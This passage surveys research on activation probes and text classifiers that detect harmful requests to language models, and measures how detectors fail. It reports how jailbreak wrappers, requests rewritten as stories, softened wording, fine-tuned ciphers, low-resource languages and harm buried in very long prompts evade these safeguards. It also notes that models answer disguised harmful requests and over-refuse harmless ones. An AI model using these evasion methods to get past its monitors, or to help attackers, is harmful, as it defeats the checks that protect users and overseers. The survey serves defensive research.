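Mishra and colleagues also show that a probe may respond to the model's decision to refuse or answer, and not only to the request. They compared readings at the last token of the request with readings at the last token before the model's answer, using pairs of models and only prompts that one model refused and the other answered. A score that reflected just the request could not follow both models' decisions on these prompts. For each score, they combined the AUROCs for predicting each model's own refusals into a statistic that is 0 if the score is the same for all models. For one published detector, Latent Guard, the statistic was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the answer. A direct estimate of each model's probability of refusing reached 0.45.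 A probe that reads the later position therefore partly reflects the model's own decision, and is likely to fail when a disguised request gets the model to comply.

A probe trained on more varied data can at least partly separate topic from request. Schwarz fitted probes on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, using methods that adjust for how activations vary within each class. On three models, the best of these methods had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs, none of which were used in training. With thresholds set on separate prompts from the broader collection, this method and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. Probes trained on the matched pairs themselves did better, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs.

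That last result does not prove that probes can learn intent. Word-based classifiers trained on the same pairs reached about 0.955, so the harmful and harmless halves must have differed systematically in wording. What a probe learns appears to depend mainly on how the harmful and harmless examples in its training data differ. If they differ in topic, punctuation or sentence form as well as in purpose, training does not favor purpose over the other differences.

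### Requiring evidence from several windows

The training objective can also encourage shortcuts. If a long text is judged by its highest-scoring passage, a few technical terms can determine the result. Probes that read only the last token can instead miss harmful content. Doda (2026) found in *Before the Last Token* that last-token probes missed many jailbreaks even though earlier tokens contained evidence of harm that the probe could recognise, while taking the maximum over all tokens flagged too many safe prompts.

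He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to reduce such false alarms by changing how the probe learns. Their main concern is conversations about chemical and biological weapons, where legitimate experts use much the same terms as attackers. They build on Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which averages token scores over sixteen-token windows and learns mainly from the highest-scoring ones. He and colleagues instead select the $K$ highest-scoring windows, with $K = 8$, and give them equal weight. If $\bar z_{(1)}$ is the average token score in the top window, $\bar z_{(2)}$ that in the next, and so on, the score of the whole text is

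$$S_{\text{top}} = \frac{\bar z_{(1)} + \bar z_{(2)} + \dots + \bar z_{(K)}}{K}.$$

The cross-entropy penalty then compares $\sigma(S_{\text{top}})$ with the label of the whole exchange. The probe classifies a text as harmful with confidence only if the average score of the eight highest-scoring windows is high, and as harmless only if even those windows score low.

The second change penalises uneven scores in harmless texts. The window that ends at token $t$, with average score $\bar z_t$, receives a weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/\tau_s)$, which is larger for more suspicious windows, with $\tau_s$ controlling how sharply the weight rises. From these weights the method computes a weighted average score $\mu$ and the weighted variance around it:

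$$\mathcal L_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) If all windows in a text score the same, the variance is zero. If one passage about a pathogen stands out from an otherwise calm conversation, the variance rises, and training pushes the probe to react less to that passage. The full objective is

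$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{Top-}K} + \lambda(1-y)\,\mathcal L_{\text{var}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{Top-}K}$ is the cross-entropy penalty and $\lambda = 0.01$. The factor $(1-y)$ switches the variance term off for harmful texts, in which the evidence may legitimately come in separate bursts. When He and colleagues applied it to harmful texts as well, performance fell.

As the formulas are written, the first change does not require high scores in more than one place. Neighbouring windows share fifteen of their sixteen tokens, so all eight selected windows can contain the same spike. Suppose one token in a long harmless text scores 30 and all the others score −2. The sixteen windows containing that token each average 0, so the top eight also average 0, the same as the single highest window. In a case like this, only the variance penalty discourages the probe from relying on one word.

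On the biological test data, He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in recall at 1% false positives over strong probes of the same kind. The gain is relative, so a recall of 50% would rise to about 68%. The baseline already had an AUROC of 0.974, which again shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still have much room for improvement.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. In the chemical domain, the researchers used a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 78.9% to 81.0% with the eight-window rule and to 81.7% with the variance penalty added, but results varied by more than two points between runs. The improvement was steadier on Qwen3-8B, from 73.5% to 76.2%. Changing which activations the probe read made a larger difference than the rule or the penalty. Reading the output of each layer's MLP block, a component of the layer, instead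 of the running vector that the layers update added 6.6 to 12 points in this domain.

Long conversations between experts are still a problem for the probe, because a sustained technical discussion can produce high scores in many windows, the same pattern that the method uses to identify harm. The researchers suggest combining the window scores with a model of the whole conversation. Their probes could also recognise enciphered requests once the underlying model had learned to read the cipher, which is further evidence that probes can respond to more than surface vocabulary. But the researchers did not test attackers who design their requests to evade the probe, and they note that such an attacker could dilute the evidence by surrounding a request with harmless text.

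## Requests reworded or disguised in ordinary language

Few studies test a detector against both jailbreak wrappers and payload transformations. Kramár and colleagues did so while developing the probes for Gemini. The probe they selected missed fewer requests in known jailbreak wrappers than in plain form, but about five times as many once a model had rewritten them as stories.

### How Google tested its probes

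The study covers cyber misuse, such as requests for help breaking into a computer system. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected probe combines two of the aggregation rules described earlier. It computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each window of ten tokens, then keeps the highest average.

No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the sets also contain different kinds of prompts. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts are all about coding in the test set but unrelated to it in the validation set. The wrapped and rewritten requests appear only in the test data, so the probes could not learn those disguises in training.

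Kramár and colleagues used the validation data to choose the best of 100 training runs for each probe design and to set its threshold. These data contain plain attacks and ordinary harmless prompts. If $m$ is the miss rate on the attacks and $f$ the false-positive rate on the harmless prompts, the chosen threshold minimises

$$\frac{5m + 50f}{55}.$$

Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if recall rises by more than ten points for each additional percentage point of false alarms. Harmless security questions have a weight of 2, but they affect only the test error because the validation data include none.

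To produce the wrapped requests, the researchers applied published jailbreaks to the harmful test prompts. Some of these jailbreaks may alter the request as well as surround it. For the disguised requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a natural part of a story. To check whether the answers were still harmful, an automated grader compared each one with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if it evaded the detector and drew an answer at least as harmful as that baseline.

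The paper leaves unclear whether the total used to calculate miss rates included rewrites that drew harmless answers. If it did, the published figures are closer to the attacker's success rate, and the miss rate on rewrites that drew harmful answers would be higher.

### Wrappers and narratives compared

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each detector missed. The two Gemini models serve as text classifiers, and each receives the request with instructions for judging it.

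| Detector | Plain requests | Known jailbreak wrappers | Rewritten as narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The test set contains 431 narratives, of which the probe missed 183, Flash 89 and Pro 146. The gap between the probe and Flash is unlikely to be chance, but Flash also flagged 14.09% of harmless security questions, against 6.71% for the probe, so it may catch more disguised attacks partly because it flags security topics more readily. Pro flagged as many of the harmless questions as the probe and missed fewer narratives, but it missed almost twice as many plain requests.

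The result for wrappers is less surprising given how the selected probe combines its scores. A wrapper leaves the request's words in place. Suppose the highest-scoring window in the plain request scores $a$ and the highest-scoring window in the wrapper scores $b$. If the wrapper does not change the request's activations, the wrapped text scores at least

$$\max(a, b) \ge a,$$

so adding text cannot hide the request. A probe that averages over the whole text has no such protection, and a linear probe using the mean missed 13.69% of plain requests and 70.48% of wrapped ones.

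This explains why a wrapper might not help the attacker, but not why it would improve detection. The miss rate fell from 8.58% to 2.41%, so something in the wrapped prompts must have scored above the threshold when the plain requests did not. Either the wrapper raised the scores of the request's own tokens, or the probe gave high scores to the wrapper's tokens.

If the probe is responding to the wrapper, it might also flag harmless requests in the same wrapping. Kramár and colleagues' harmless test data include no wrapped requests, but Mishra and colleagues tested this on a different detector, Latent Guard. It compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. They added its miss rate on wrapped harmful requests to its false-positive rate on wrapped harmless ones. The total was between 78% and 96% in all fifteen models, compared with 100% for random guessing.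 A low miss rate on wrapped attacks is therefore hard to interpret without a false-positive rate on wrapped harmless requests.

The Gemini study also doesn't mention checking that the wrapped requests still drew harmful answers. In Luo and colleagues' audit, failed attacks tended to get higher harm scores than successful ones, so the probe may miss more than 2.41% of the wrapped requests that work.

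### Why narratives also evade text classifiers

Rewriting a request as a story removes the passage that would have scored highest. The purpose can then be detected only from the story as a whole, but the probe's score comes from a window of only ten tokens. The same disguise also more than doubled the miss rates of Flash and Pro, and Pro missed a third of the narratives it had written itself. Both models can use the whole text, so short windows cannot be the main problem.

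More plausibly, probes and text classifiers both rely on a request stating its aim openly. A story about an intrusion also resembles much legitimate fiction, so a classifier that flagged all such stories would be of little use. Better instructions might help a text classifier, but the researchers tested eight alternative sets of instructions on plain attacks and ordinary prompts, and none reduced both missed attacks and false alarms.

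The selected probe may read activations from the wrong layer. In *Truth Lies Deep*, Rahman (2026) trained probes on openly harmful and safe prompts in three small models, then tested them on 100 harmful requests disguised as film scripts, role-play and similar tasks. Probes about 15% of the way through the models detected 58% to 65% of the disguised requests, while a probe near the end detected as few as 18%. Rahman suggests that the harm is detectable in early layers before the story's context suppresses the signal.

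However, the paper gives no false-positive rate for harmless stories. An early-layer probe that flagged fiction in general, or flagged more prompts of every kind, would produce the same result. The test also used only 100 prompts and models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, so the result is a reason to test early layers in larger models but not yet to prefer them.

### Fewer misses at the cost of more false alarms

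Several other probes in the Gemini study missed far fewer narratives than the selected probe. The next table shows their miss rates and their false-positive rates on four kinds of harmless text.

| Probe | Narratives missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Security questions flagged | Long coding prompts flagged | Security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-trained, maximum over tokens | 3.94% | 1.88% | 17.45% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
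| Linear, moving average | 14.15% | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Rolling attention, maximum over tokens | 22.97% | 0.5% | 12.75% | 1.85% | 11.48% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 27.61% | 0.1% | 5.37% | 1.72% | 6.56% |
| Selected probe | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 11.48% |

The probe in the top row caught 96% of the narratives, but it also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security and 44% of long, harmless coding prompts. These false positive rates are too high for a company to block users based on the probe's output. The linear probe in the second row has much the same problem.

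Still, missing fewer narratives did not always mean raising more false alarms. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs and keeps the best, found a design that missed fewer narratives than the selected probe and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four kinds of harmless text, though it did worse on wrapped requests, missing 11.28%. Another probe, not in the table, flagged 82% of long harmless prompts and still missed 38.52% of the narratives. So some designs are better than others, but none in the study combined a low miss rate on narratives with tolerable false alarms.

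The threshold also makes a large difference. In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic fifty times as heavily as missed attacks, instead of ten times. Under that weighting, the selected design flagged only 2.01% of harmless security questions, but it missed 16.71% of plain requests and 69.61% of narratives. The miss rate rose most in absolute terms for disguised requests, presumably because many of them score only slightly above the lower threshold set by the ten-to-one weighting.

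Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite work arguing that such a reduction is extremely hard, if not impossible, to achieve. Their own test was fairly mild. Although they call it adaptive red teaming, the final version made only one attempt at each request, with no feedback from the detector. They had tried giving the rewriting model feedback over several turns, but this did no better than the same number of independent first attempts. A person who can retry after each failure should therefore succeed more often than the rates in the table, unless the company notices the failures.

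*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a more recent probe for the same domain, which detected 93.1% of harmful passages in unseen recordings of AI agents at work, with a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless recordings. That figure does not separate disguised requests from plain ones, so it does not show that the gap has narrowed.

### Signals that persist when a jailbreak succeeds

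One reason to expect activation probes to withstand disguises is that a model's activations may still signal harm when it answers a disguised request. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for such signals in individual attention heads, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They kept only pairs in which the model refused a harmful request but answered an attacked version of it. About 10,000 attacks yielded 176 such pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

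The researchers measured how far each attention head's output pushed the model towards refusal, using a direction calculated as a difference of averages. In the first thirteen layers of Llama-3, 118 of 416 heads responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Successful attacks left 80 of these roughly unchanged, weakened 21 and strengthened 17. The weakened heads were mostly in the earliest layers. When the researchers suppressed them, the model answered nearly all the requests it had refused, but suppressing random heads had little effect.

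A successful jailbreak weakens the harm-related signal but does not eliminate it. In Llama-3's later layers, average activation along the refusal direction was 28% lower under attack than for the plain harmful requests. In Llama-2, it was 44% lower.

The researchers then built a detector that averages the strongest signals from many heads. They tested it on seven models and ten public datasets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The detector's overall score ranged from 0.752 on Llama-2-7B to 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, while the text classifier WildGuard scored 0.880. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the detector scored between 0.837 and 0.943, below WildGuard's 0.978.

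These are good results for a detector that needs no gradient-based training, but the researchers chose its threshold to maximise F1, not to keep false alarms rare. The Llama-3-8B version flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse, while the model itself refused 67% of them.

Yin and colleagues say little about reworded requests. Their analysis of individual tokens separates the original request from the attack template, which is possible only when the request remains recognisable, as it does inside a wrapper. The detection benchmarks mix wrappers with other disguises, and the study gives no separate figure for reworded requests.

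The token analysis suggests that the signal may be lost when a request is reworded. In the strengthened heads, the extra activation came mainly from the template's tokens, while the request's tokens contributed about as much as they did in the weakened heads. This supports the idea that wrappers can look suspicious in themselves. A request rewritten in ordinary language has no template to activate those heads.

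### Rewording with the intent held constant

Turning a request into a story changes its length, genre and vocabulary at once. Karne varied only how openly the request states its aim. He took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and used a language model to complete a set of three wordings (blunt, direct and indirect) for each. Two LLM judges checked that the intent stayed the same, and human annotators confirmed this on a sample.

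The table shows how often three activation-based detectors and four text classifiers flagged each wording at a 1% false positive rate, and how often the protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered.

| | Blunt | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe flags | 94% | 79% | 43% |
| Attention-weighted probe flags | 99% | 94% | 45% |
| Latent Guard flags | 87% | 72% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 flags | 94% | 77% | 15% |
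| Qwen3Guard flags | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| WildGuard flags | 99% | 88% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard flags | 76% | 74% | 59% |
| Model answers | 2% | 11% | 53% |

The attention-weighted probe missed 1% of the blunt requests but 55% of the reworded ones, even though the rewording used no story or code and was not designed to target the detector. Text classifiers were not consistently better or worse. The most robust detector was gpt-oss-safeguard, a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI that reasons about a written policy, but it caught the fewest blunt requests.

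The model refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The three activation-based detectors each missed between 259 and 270 of these, or at least three in four. Two automated graders, judging the answers against the original request, agreed that the model had given at least one harmful answer in 297 of the 344 cases, which suggests that most of the softer requests were not milder ones that the model was right to answer.

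Karne's measurements inside the model help explain why the model and its detectors fail together. He computed a harm direction from Gemma's activations and measured each request's position along it, in standard deviations of ordinary prompts. Those 344 requests scored 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer wording than in the blunt one. Latent Guard relies on essentially this measurement, and the requests that the model answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5, below its threshold of 2.1. The model has largely stopped producing the harm signal for these requests, so a probe cannot recover it, at least from this direction.

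An experiment by Karne suggests that bluntness itself makes the text classifier Qwen3Guard more likely to flag a request as harmful. Karne calculated how the classifier's activations change when a harmless request becomes blunter, then added that change to its activations on indirect harmful requests without altering their text. The classifier then flagged 96% of them, up from 26%, while adding a random change of the same size had no effect. The experiment tested only one text classifier, so it does not establish that activation probes make the same mistake, but the table shows the pattern one would expect if they did.

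Some kinds of rewording do less damage. Mishra and colleagues compared surface changes, such as slang, dialect and misspellings, with persuasive framing, meaning arguments that present a request as legitimate. Surface changes lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08 with 100 training examples per class and by 0.02 with 2,000. Persuasive framing lowered it by 0.10 to 0.37, and more training data did not help. An ordinary linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class overcame the framing, but the sentence-embedding classifiers did not.

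This is encouraging for probes, but they were still unreliable on the full set of reworded prompts. With its threshold set to flag harmless prompts as often as each model refused them, typically 4.5% of the time, the linear probe caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts. The models themselves refused 32.1%. On unmodified prompts from familiar sources, the activation-based detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

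Surface changes can do more harm to probes for other properties. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, even when only individual words changed. Each probe therefore needs to be tested for robustness to paraphrase.

Lowering the threshold catches more indirect requests but still misses many. When Karne allowed 10% false positives on Gemma's harm direction, half of the indirect requests that the model answered still scored below the threshold. The false alarms would also disproportionately affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive topics. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that harm probes on four families of models already flagged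 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

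## Encoded requests and whether the model can decode them

A reworded request is still readable to any detector that understands the language, but an encoded one can look like gibberish or unrelated text, so a filter that searches for harmful content finds none. An encoded request helps an attacker only if the model recovers its meaning. The model does this in its activations, which a probe reads, so in principle the probe can detect any encoded request that the model can decode.

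How far this argument holds depends on whether the model can decode the request. If it cannot, its activations contain no sign of harm, but it is also unlikely to give a harmful answer. If it can decode the request unaided, even a probe trained only on plain text should detect a sign of harm. The same should be true if somebody has fine-tuned the model to read a cipher by training it further on examples. However, fine-tuning could also change the activations so much that the old probe no longer works on them.

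Models often fail to decode unfamiliar ciphers. In *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn new languages from examples, GPT-5.1 had to decipher texts without being told the cipher, and its results had almost nothing in common with the originals. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 19 encodings. Llama-3.1-8B could decode at least some prompts in seven of them, and Mistral-7B in five. Larger models tend to be better at decoding ciphers, so an encoding that is useless to attackers now may work on a later model.

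### Probes trained only on plain text

He and colleagues tested the argument directly. They took four probes trained to detect requests about biological weapons in plain text, including one trained with their segment-level method, and ran them on messages in five character-level ciphers. On the original Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers and left the probes unchanged, the AUROC rose to between 0.965 and 0.989, compared with 0.999 for their own probe on plain text.

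The rise in scores after fine-tuning is convincing evidence that the probes respond to decoded meaning. The probes and ciphers did not change, so differences in length or punctuation between harmful and harmless messages cannot explain the rise. Such differences may explain why the scores before fine-tuning were slightly above chance. In Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, classifying prompts by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654.

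It is less clear how well the probes would work in use, because He and colleagues give no recall at 1% false positives for the enciphered messages. The AUROC sets a minimum. At false-positive rates below $f$, recall cannot be higher than it is at $f$, so

$$\text{recall at } f \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{f}.$$

With $f = 0.01$, an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a recall of at least 90%. An AUROC of 0.989 is compatible with a recall of zero, although the real recall is probably much higher.

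The test was also easy in other ways. The ciphers were simple, and the attacker did not try to evade the probe. The near-perfect result on plain text suggests that the harmless messages were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones, and the matched pairs discussed earlier show how much that can inflate a probe's measured performance.

### Where the decoded meaning appears

A model may decode an encoded request at a layer or token that a probe does not read. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, studied a 70-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned to write its reasoning in a simple cipher. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts a layer's activations directly into the words they most strongly predict. At intermediate to late layers, these words were often the English translation of the enciphered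 text. The translation was best around layer 58 and much worse at layer 40. The experiment concerned the model's own reasoning, not a user's request, but it suggests that a probe halfway through a model could miss a meaning that becomes clear in later layers.

A probe that reads only the last token can also miss evidence of harm at earlier tokens, as Doda found with jailbreaks. A model might decode a request only while writing its reasoning or answer, too late for a probe that reads only the prompt to detect it. The probes of He and colleagues are less exposed to these problems because they combine activations from all layers and can score each new token of a conversation.

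A probe can also miss a request that the model understands. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a classifier on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. When they trained it only on English and tested it on requests embedded in short computer programs, its accuracy was close to chance (50%). When they added fewer than five examples of the new format to the training data, its accuracy was close to 100%. A model of this size can surely read a sentence inside a simple program, so the activations probably already contained the information, and the classifier was not using it. The harmful and harmless texts came from different collections, though, so the examples may have taught the classifier to tell the collections apart.

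### Ciphers absent from the probe's training

Ciphers are a particular concern for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer can teach a model a private cipher using training data that looks harmless, then use the cipher to send harmful requests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for testing defences against this attack. It contains models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes, such as answering questions about proteins, and models fine-tuned on seven ciphers.

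Their probe is linear and reads the last token at layer 32 of Llama-3.1-70B. They trained it on activations from several of the fine-tuned models at once, including four with ciphers, and held out the other three ciphers for testing. The table shows the share of enciphered harmful prompts that each detector caught.

| Detector | New version of a familiar letter cipher | New way of hiding text in verse | Cipher family absent from training |
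|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, asked to judge the input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Separate Claude model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The probe flagged at most 0.4% of harmless prompts. It outperformed the two language-model monitors most clearly when the message was hidden in verse, which does not look like a cipher. The probe was trained on a related method of hiding text, and it caught 100% of the messages hidden that way, while the Claude monitor caught 45.8%.

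But these results don't show that the probe recognises harm in unfamiliar ciphers, because the benchmark has no harmless enciphered prompts. Every cipher example in the probe's training data was harmful, so the probe could have learned to flag all ciphers. The two language-model monitors were told to watch for encoded messages, so they may also have flagged any enciphered prompt. A company might be happy to block all enciphered messages, since few customers need them, but this would also block a customer who had fine-tuned a model to handle encoded text for a legitimate reason.

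The same gap makes another result hard to interpret. When Youstra and colleagues trained their CIFR probe only on plain text, it did poorly on unseen ciphers, whereas He and colleagues' probes did well. Adding a single family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved the CIFR probe. This could mean that the probe needed enciphered examples to recognise harm in enciphered text, or that it had learned the shortcut of treating ciphers as harmful. Other differences between the studies could explain the conflict without any shortcut. The CIFR probe reads one token at one layer, and its results depend on a threshold, which AUROC does not.

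Youstra and colleagues also found that models with about eight billion parameters reasoned too poorly in cipher for these attacks to work well. In a model of that size, the probes used by He and colleagues still detected harm after fine-tuning. Recognising that an enciphered message concerns a weapon may be easier than giving useful instructions in reply. If so, a probe could start detecting harm before the cipher becomes very useful to an attacker.

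### Detectors that read only the text

A detector that reads only the text must itself recognise and decode the encoding. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) does this with a preprocessor that searches prompts for a few known patterns, decodes what it finds and passes the plain text to a classifier. This is sensible for common encodings, but the preprocessor cannot decode a private cipher that a customer has taught to one model.

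Most text classifiers have no such step. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts in each of their 19 encodings. Neither classifier blocked more than two of the 100 prompts in any of the twelve character ciphers. Results varied widely on encodings that changed only the look of the text. For one of these encodings, Llama Guard blocked 85 prompts and WildGuard blocked none.

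Text classifiers are often language models, so Zhang and colleagues could use probes to check whether the classifiers had decoded a harmful prompt but still let it through. They trained each probe on plain prompts and tested it on encoded ones. The probes appeared to detect harm in 17 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard, according to an ordinary significance test. But the language models underlying these classifiers could decode prompts in only 7 and 5 encodings, respectively, so many of the apparent detections must have been false.

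One cause was prompt length. Another was that the test prompts were encoded versions of the probe's training prompts, so the probe could score well by recognising prompts it had already seen. When the researchers tested only on new prompts, the highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. After all their checks, three encodings remained for each classifier, none of them a real cipher. In one of them, Llama Guard passed about 8 of the 100 harmful prompts even though the probe detected harm in them, and WildGuard passed about 7. More safety training might help with these prompts, but not with prompts that the classifier cannot decode.

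Verma and colleagues compared their activation-based classifier with text classifiers on 20 ciphers. It was 73% accurate on enciphered prompts, against 25% for Llama Guard 3 and 21% for PolyGuard, which was 94% accurate in widely used languages. One text classifier, a strict version of AegisGuard, did better, at 83%. It may have been flagging unfamiliar text in general, which would raise its score because most of the test sets contain only harmful prompts. The activation-based classifier also had an advantage, because its training data included eight of the 20 ciphers.

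*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient text filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The danger is greatest when the filter has much less computing power than the model, because the model can then decode things that the filter cannot. This is a reason to read the model's activations, but a simple probe may still miss what the model has decoded.

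### Harmful requests in other languages

The same question applies to translated requests, which occur more naturally than encoded ones. A model may understand a harmful request in Swahili well enough to answer it, but a probe trained on English may not detect the harm.

He et al. trained their probe only on English, and it performed almost as well on conversations in other languages, with an AUROC of 0.9966 compared with 0.9988 on English. The 0.9966 figure pools all the other languages, however, so it could hide worse performance on low-resource languages, which have little training text and tend to give models the most trouble.

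Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models across 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones, such as Khmer and Yoruba. Yet a harm direction computed from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, so a threshold set on English and similar languages could miss them. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved the results considerably.

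That would be an easy fix, but it may work only when the harmless prompts are obviously harmless, as they were in this study. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, once with ordinary harmless instructions and once with harmless prompts from XSTest that sound harmful. The table gives the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B.

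| Languages | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmful-sounding harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin | 0.999–1.000 | 0.964–0.993 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931–0.981 |
| Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | 0.977–0.998 | 0.561–0.791 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern. In Amharic, both models' probes were close to chance on the harder test, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Lowering it to catch more harmful requests would also block many innocent questions.

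Poor translation could also explain the drop in AUROC, because Balani and Panda translated the prompts by machine. They translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two. This makes poor translation less likely as the main cause, but translating back can miss some errors. XSTest relies on phrases such as "kill a Python process", and a literal translation could sound violent in the new language and still translate back into perfect English.

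The number of tokens per word also seems to matter, and it accounts for roughly half of the relationship between a language's resources and the fall in AUROC. With only nine languages, the researchers could not separate the two causes.

The scores for high-resource languages may also be too high. Balani and Panda tested their probe on translations of its training prompts, much as Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on encoded copies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, recognising familiar prompts added 0.15 to 0.24 to the AUROC in several encodings that left the text largely readable, and almost nothing where the model could not decode the text. A similar effect here would raise scores most in the languages the model knows best and exaggerate the gap between them and the others. Testing the probe on prompts that did not appear in its training data in any language would show how much of the gap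 is real.

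## Harm spread across long texts, conversations and separate requests

A detector still receives a translated or enciphered request whole. An attacker can also spread the harm out by burying a few harmful lines in a very long document, letting the purpose emerge over several turns of conversation, or sending separate requests that each look harmless. The long document still contains the whole request, and so does the conversation once the model has read every turn. With separate requests, the model may never represent the harmful purpose, in which case a probe can't detect it.

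### A few harmful lines in a long text

Suppose five neighbouring tokens in a 100-token text score 4, the other 95 score −1, and the detector flags any text whose overall score is above 0. Averaging over all the tokens gives −0.75, so the text passes. Taking the maximum gives 4, and averaging over a ten-token window that holds all five harmful tokens gives 1.5, so either of these methods flags the text.

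A lower threshold would let the mean catch this text but not much longer ones. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens score $a$ and the rest score $-c$, the mean is

$$S_{\text{mean}} = -c + \frac{k(a+c)}{n}.$$

Only the second term distinguishes this text from a harmless one in which every token scores $-c$. In the example it equals $25/n$, which is 0.25 at 100 tokens but less than 0.00003 at 900,000. Ordinary variation between texts would hide a difference that small.

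Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. Most of each prompt was harmless computer code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. They had trained all but one of the probes only on short prompts, and had set all the thresholds using short prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
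|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted probe, also trained on long texts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Selected probe, rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum over tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum over tokens, twenty scoring vectors | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
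| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The linear probe's failure is what the formula predicts. The attention-weighted probe is more surprising, since it can in principle learn to ignore harmless code. But its weights have to add up to 1 over the whole text, so a million tokens with tiny weights can still outweigh twenty important ones. If the score that determines a token's weight is higher by $g$ for the $k$ harmful tokens than for all the others, the harmful tokens together receive the share

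$$\frac{k e^{g}}{k e^{g} + n - k}.$$

For twenty harmful tokens to receive half the weight, $g$ has to be about 2.2 in a text of 200 tokens and about 10.8 in a text of a million. A probe that has only seen short texts has little reason to learn such a large gap. (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that this kind of weighting causes too many alarms on long texts, but in their results the probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks.)

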